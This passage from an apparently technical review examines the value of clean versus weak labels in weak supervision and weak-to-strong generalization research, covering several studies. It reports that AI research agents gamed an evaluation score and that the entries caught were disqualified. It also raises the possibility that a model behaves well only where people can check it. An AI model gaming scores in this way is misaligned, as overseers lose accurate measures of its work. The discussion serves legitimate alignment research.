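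The average of 22 labels per class is misleading for the same reason. A random sample of 200 sentences would contain fewer than 20 unfair clauses, or about two of each kind. Claude9 would therefore have fewer than 5 clean labels per class for these clauses, a range where Zhu and colleagues also found that weak supervision does better.

So the two sets of results mostly agree on how many examples per class a pretrained model needs, but they differ more in what this means in practice. Annotation time depends on the total number of labels, and a task with 77 classes or very rare ones needs many labels even if 13 per class are enough. At half a minute each, labeling 1,000 banking questions takes about eight hours. Finding 13 examples of a rare unfair clause could require a lawyer to read thousands of sentences.

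Writing rules also takes time and clean labels. Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs by looking at clean examples from the training set: 250 for Amazon31 (in line with earlier work on Banking77), another 250 for the new ChemProt rules, and 24 for Claude9. The crossover points count only validation labels, so they exclude these examples.

Counting the 250 examples used to create the rules makes a large difference for Banking77. CFT scored 0.752 with 250 validation labels, but those examples bring its total to 500, and direct fine-tuning on 500 labels also scored 0.752. On Amazon31, 250 more labels would cancel most or all of CFT's small lead. On Claude9, 24 more labels are far too few to close the gap.

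This accounting may be too harsh, because someone could use the same 250 examples twice, first to write the rules and then for CFT. If the reused examples worked as well as fresh ones, CFT on Banking77 would score about 0.822 with 500 labels in total. But they may work less well, because people write rules to fit their examples. The weak labels will therefore tend to agree with those examples, and the agreement test suggests that a model learns less from examples like these. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

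### Using clean labels to judge weak ones

*CAVA* (Mai, Lin and Nguyen, 2026) seems to reverse the 2023 finding. It reports that 2,000 clean labels were more useful for judging weak labels than for training a model.

Their weak labels are complementary labels, which name a class that an image does *not* belong to. It is often quicker to see that a blurry photo does not show a truck than to decide whether it shows a ship or an airplane. A correct complementary label carries little information because it rules out only one class, but a wrong one does a lot of damage because it trains the model to rule out the right answer.

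CAVA looks for these errors by comparing each image with a small set of clean images that have ordinary labels. If a photo is labeled "not a cat" but closely resembles the clean images of cats, the label is probably wrong. If "not a cat" is wrong, the photo must show a cat, so CAVA can return it to the training data with the ordinary label "cat".

Mai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, using complementary labels for all 50,000 training images, a quarter of which were wrong. They used 2,000 clean labels to find the errors and trained a network that reached 91.57% accuracy. An identical network trained from scratch on the 2,000 clean labels alone reached 71.52%, and one trained on 10,000 clean labels reached 88.79%.

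Clean labels have a much larger role here than in ordinary model selection. They help to judge 50,000 labels one by one and turn thousands of them into ordinary labels, whereas model selection uses them to choose among a few hundred settings.

But the 91.57% depends on far more than 2,000 clean labels. To compare images, CAVA uses features from another network, and in the main experiments that network had been trained on the correct labels of all 50,000 images. On its own, it classifies 93.07% of the test images correctly. Mai and colleagues disclose this and repeat the experiment with other features:

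| Source of the features | CAVA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Network trained on all 50,000 clean labels | 91.57% |
| CLIP, pretrained on images and captions | 87.91% |
| Network trained only on the 2,000 clean labels | 75.22% |

The last row is the fairest comparison with training from scratch, and there CAVA's lead shrinks from 20 points to less than 4.

The CLIP row needs a different comparison, because anyone who has CLIP can also use it to learn directly from the clean labels. Mai and colleagues built a simple classifier that does this as part of their method, and estimated its error at 10.7% by classifying each of the 2,000 clean images using the others. That means an accuracy of about 89.3%, slightly higher than CAVA's 87.91%. The two accuracies were measured on different images, so the small difference means little, but CAVA no longer has a large advantage.

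The advantage of clean labels is clearer with real complementary labels from crowd workers, about 4% of which were wrong. CAVA reached at most 81.84% with CLIP features, compared with an estimated 89.6% for the simple classifier. The 2023 finding therefore holds here too, given a good pretrained model.

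## What the finding means for weak-to-strong supervision

Weak labels can also come from a less capable language model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied this case in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to learn how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. People could judge such a system's work only imperfectly, so their labels would be weak. The researchers simulated this by having a small model supervise a large one.

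### A small model as the supervisor

They split each dataset in half and fine-tuned the small model on the clean labels of the first half. This model then labeled the second half, and they fine-tuned the large model on its labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the large model on clean labels, which gives the "strong ceiling". The performance gap recovered (PGR) places the result between the two:

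$$\text{PGR} = \frac{P_{\text{weak-to-strong}} - P_{\text{weak}}}{P_{\text{strong ceiling}} - P_{\text{weak}}}.$$

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) reports a test on science questions in which the supervisor, GPT-2, was 64.7% accurate. A much larger model, Qwen-14B, reached 77.9% when trained on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% when trained on clean ones. The PGR is therefore $(77.9 - 64.7)/(93.4 - 64.7) \approx 0.46$. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, GPT-2 was about equally accurate, but the PGR was only 0.04.

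Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, chess puzzles, and reward modeling, the task of predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer. The large models nearly always outperformed their supervisors. The largest often had a PGR above 50% on the language tasks, but usually around 10% in reward modeling.

One likely reason for the good results on language tasks is that a small model's mistakes are harder to copy than a keyword rule's. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, even though training rewarded agreement. In a separate test with artificial errors, students also did better when the errors were harder to copy.

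Burns and colleagues describe their problem as "a special type of weakly supervised learning", but they do not cite "Weaker Than You Think". Applying its findings to their experiments is therefore an inference.

### Stopping with clean labels

On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used weak validation labels to decide when to stop training. For comparison, they also tested stopping with clean labels, which raised the median PGR by 10 percentage points over stopping with weak labels and by 15 points over training to the end. If the gap is as wide as in the science example, 10 points of PGR equal about 3 points of accuracy.

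They called this "cheating" and wrote that it is not a valid method, because nobody would have clean labels for a task that people cannot judge. The 10 points are also a slightly high estimate of what clean validation labels are worth. The researchers picked the stopping point with the test labels and reported the score on those same labels, so some of the gain is luck.

The benefit depended on the gap between the two models. When the gap was small, performance usually kept rising until the end of training. When the gap was large, performance often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data, and clean labels beat weak ones by 15 points instead of 10. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found a similar pattern in small image-style networks simple enough to analyze mathematically. With plenty of data, the strong network had almost no test error early on, while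 its predictions still differed from some of the weak labels. Training it until it fit all of them raised its error close to the supervisor's.

Clean labels mattered less in the experiments by Burns and colleagues than in the 2023 experiments on model selection, where, without clean labels, methods barely improved on the labeling rules. The student models of Burns and colleagues outperformed their supervisors even when the team used weak labels to decide when to stop training. But clean labels still influenced the research, because the team checked its methods against them many times during development. To limit this influence, it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

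A change to the training objective reduced the benefit of clean labels further. Write $f(x)$ for the student's prediction, $f_w(x)$ for the weak label and $\hat f(x)$ for the student's own prediction rounded to a definite yes or no. The "confidence loss" is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big),$$

where CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of error for predicted probabilities. The second term rewards the student for holding to its own answer when the supervisor disagrees, much like the self-training in BOND and COSINE. For the largest students, $\alpha$ rose to 0.75 over the first fifth of training.

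With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the gap between the models was large, using clean labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training now added only about 5 points. The method uses some outside knowledge, because it sets the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counts as "yes". That was right for these tasks because the researchers had balanced the classes.

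In another experiment, Burns and colleagues put five clean examples in the prompt for seven of the language tasks and did no fine-tuning. For the largest models, this was competitive with fine-tuning on clean labels on many of the tasks. Someone with enough clean labels to choose when to stop training might therefore have done better by putting them in the prompt. Burns and colleagues caution that similar questions probably appeared in the pretraining data, which would make prompting look more effective than it would be on new tasks.

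### Putting a price on each label

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) asked how to divide a fixed budget between weak and clean labels. They trained Llama-3 8B first on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on clean ones, as in CFT. Both stages used early stopping, and the validation labels counted toward the budget.

They priced a clean label at one dollar and a weak one at ten cents. The table shows the best way to split each of four budgets between clean and weak labels, averaged over three datasets. The numbers of labels are approximate because they are calculated from the prices and the rounded shares.

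| Budget (dollars) | Best share of weak labels | Weak labels | Clean labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 100% | 650 | 0 | 70% |
| 257 | 90% | 1,220 | 135 | 77% |
| 1,025 | 30% | 420 | 980 | 82% |
| 4,097 | 0% | 0 | 4,097 | 87% |

The shares refer to labels, not money. With a budget of 257 dollars, nine labels in ten were weak, but the clean ones took about half of the money. With 4,097 dollars, it was best to buy no weak labels.

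This accounting follows from Zhu and colleagues' argument, but it leaves out the 8,000 clean labels used to train the small model that produced the weak ones. That is more than the largest budget in the table could buy. Leaving them out makes sense if the small model stands in for cheap human labelers. A developer who really had to train a supervisor this way could train the large model on those clean labels instead.

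Mallen and Belrose also tried buying clean labels, after the weak stage, for the examples on which the model was least certain. This is one way to choose examples without knowing which weak labels are wrong. With a budget of 257 dollars, this selection raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, about as much as the results varied between runs, and with 1,025 dollars it made no difference. Adding two weakly labeled examples to the prompt helped more at small budgets, raising accuracy from 70% to 75% at 65 dollars. The confidence loss did not help, which fits the earlier finding that it works mainly for much larger students.

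Larger models needed fewer clean labels. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, 1,024 clean examples did not reliably bring Llama-3 8B to its full performance, while 256 were enough to bring Llama-3 70B most of the way to its own. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest that OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o-mini had already been trained to answer questions and the Llama models had not. Still, it is consistent with the 2023 result on pretraining, which found that a model that has already learned more needs less labeled data to perform well.

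### Automated researchers and hidden labels

In April 2026, Anthropic published the highest PGR of these studies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine AI agents running Claude Opus 4.6. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and shared their findings. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, the student was one with 4 billion, and the task was to predict which chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days of tuning four existing methods. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and about $18,000 in computing costs.

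The agents never received the clean labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that compared them with the hidden labels and returned the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test set "essentially" a validation set. The agents also gamed the score in several ways. Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), says the company disqualified the entries it caught.

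Clean labels served much the same purpose here as in earlier weak supervision research. They were used to choose among many methods, not to train the student, and unlimited scoring gave far more chances to choose than a search through a few hundred settings.

Results on other data are a better guide to what the agents discovered. Their best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematical answers and 0.47 on checking computer code, about twice the best human-tuned result on code. The second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made performance on code worse. Wen and colleagues kept the methods the same but allowed the settings to change for the new tasks, so the test was not fully fixed in advance. Even so, the 0.47 on code suggests that the best method's success did not come only from repeated scoring.

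It is less clear that the discoveries are useful for larger models. The researchers tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, and performance improved by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full report, it had scored 0.78, not 0.97.

That method estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong, partly by comparing its labels with the large model's own preferences, and uses the estimate to correct the labels. On the production data, those preferences were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences too crudely, because they asked the model only to choose between A and B, without reasoning first.

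### What unlabeled data cannot show

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can tell from the weak labels alone whether training on them will help. They measure the gain from weak training as the supervisor's average squared error minus the student's, so a positive gain means the student is better than its supervisor.

In their example, every input has three features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each of which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. A supervisor gives the label $g = 2u + z + v$. The student can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so it learns the rule $s = 2u + z$ from these labels. The correct answer is $f = \tfrac12 u + v$ in one possible world and $f = -\tfrac12 u - v$ in the other.

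| Correct answer | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac12 u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 | −1 |
| $-\tfrac12 u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 | +3 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are identical in both worlds. The only difference is whether the part that the student ignores, $v$, was right or wrong. In the first world the supervisor was right about $v$, so ignoring it does harm. In the second it was wrong, so ignoring it helps. The formula for the gain separates what one can observe from what one cannot:

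$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(g-s)] = 6 - 5 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[f v].$$

Anyone can calculate the 6 and the 5 from unlabeled data, but the last average involves the correct answer $f$ and equals 1 in the first world and −1 in the second. Without clean labels, any procedure for guessing whether the gain is positive will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

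Here a single error-free clean label would show which of the two possible answers is correct, because they differ on every input. In general, the number of clean labels needed grows with their noise and with the inverse square of the gain, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many. This fits the 2023 finding that a few clean labels are enough for model selection, while weak labels are a poor substitute.

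Li and Cai also work out when weak and clean labels together beat every method that uses the clean ones alone. Their procedure trains a student on each supervisor's labels and uses the clean labels to choose how to combine the students. It wins when clean labels are few compared with the complexity of the task, and when the best combination is already close to the truth. The advantage ends near

$$n \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(d - k)}{R},$$

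where $n$ is the number of clean labels, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in them, and $d$ is roughly the number of things the student has to learn. $R$ is how far the best combination falls short of the best possible student, and $k$ is the number of independent choices in combining the students, usually one fewer than the number of supervisors. With three supervisors, $\sigma^2 = 1$, $d = 100$ and $R = 0.1$ (invented numbers), the advantage would end at about 980 clean labels. Halving $R$ would double that. This is another version of the crossover point, and here too better weak labels stay useful for longer.

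The proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, with settings fixed in advance, and the experiments use only synthetic data. Neither covers fine-tuning a whole language model. The nearly universal gains that Burns and colleagues measured suggest that language models are often in the favorable world, but measuring those gains required clean labels.

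### When nobody can supply clean labels

Mallen and Belrose, Wen and colleagues, and Li and Cai do not cite the 2023 paper either, but its main argument applies to any weak-to-strong experiment that uses clean labels to choose a stopping point, a setting or a method. If those labels would be available in practice, the experimenter should also report how well the strong model does when trained directly on them. The strong ceiling is not a substitute for this result, because it comes from training on a full set of clean labels instead of the few needed for selection. Mallen and Belrose make the comparison at every budget, but Wen and colleagues do not list it among their baselines.

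Weak-to-strong researchers can reply that they study tasks for which clean labels do not exist. If nobody can tell whether a very long program is safe, the baseline of training on clean labels is impossible. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) assume that the learner never sees a correct label on the target task. Under their assumptions, training on weak labels leaves an error that more data cannot remove, even if the strong model rewrites those labels first. Another procedure could remove the error in principle, but they think this procedure is probably impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

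This reply justifies leaving out the baseline, but it also rules out selecting with clean labels, so a score that depends on such selection would overstate what people could achieve on the real problem. Burns and colleagues accept this when they reject their own use of clean labels to decide when to stop training. They also use clean labels to measure success, but that is different because any experiment needs some way to find out whether a method worked.

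In practice, people may have clean labels for easier cases or related tasks. Lang and colleagues use correct answers from other datasets to train a model to predict which questions it can answer itself, then use weak labels only for the rest. In the science example, this raised the PGR from 0.46 to 0.65. Researchers can also train on these clean labels, so they can still run the direct baseline, although it now tests whether learning transfers from one task to another.

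The benefit of clean labels may not carry over to the hard cases that matter most. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy chess puzzles with clean labels, average performance improved, but performance on hard puzzles was no better than without fine-tuning. Using easy cases to choose between models could also mislead, because a model might answer correctly wherever people can check it and copy human mistakes everywhere else. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, which would make human mistakes easier to copy than those of the small supervisor models in their experiments.
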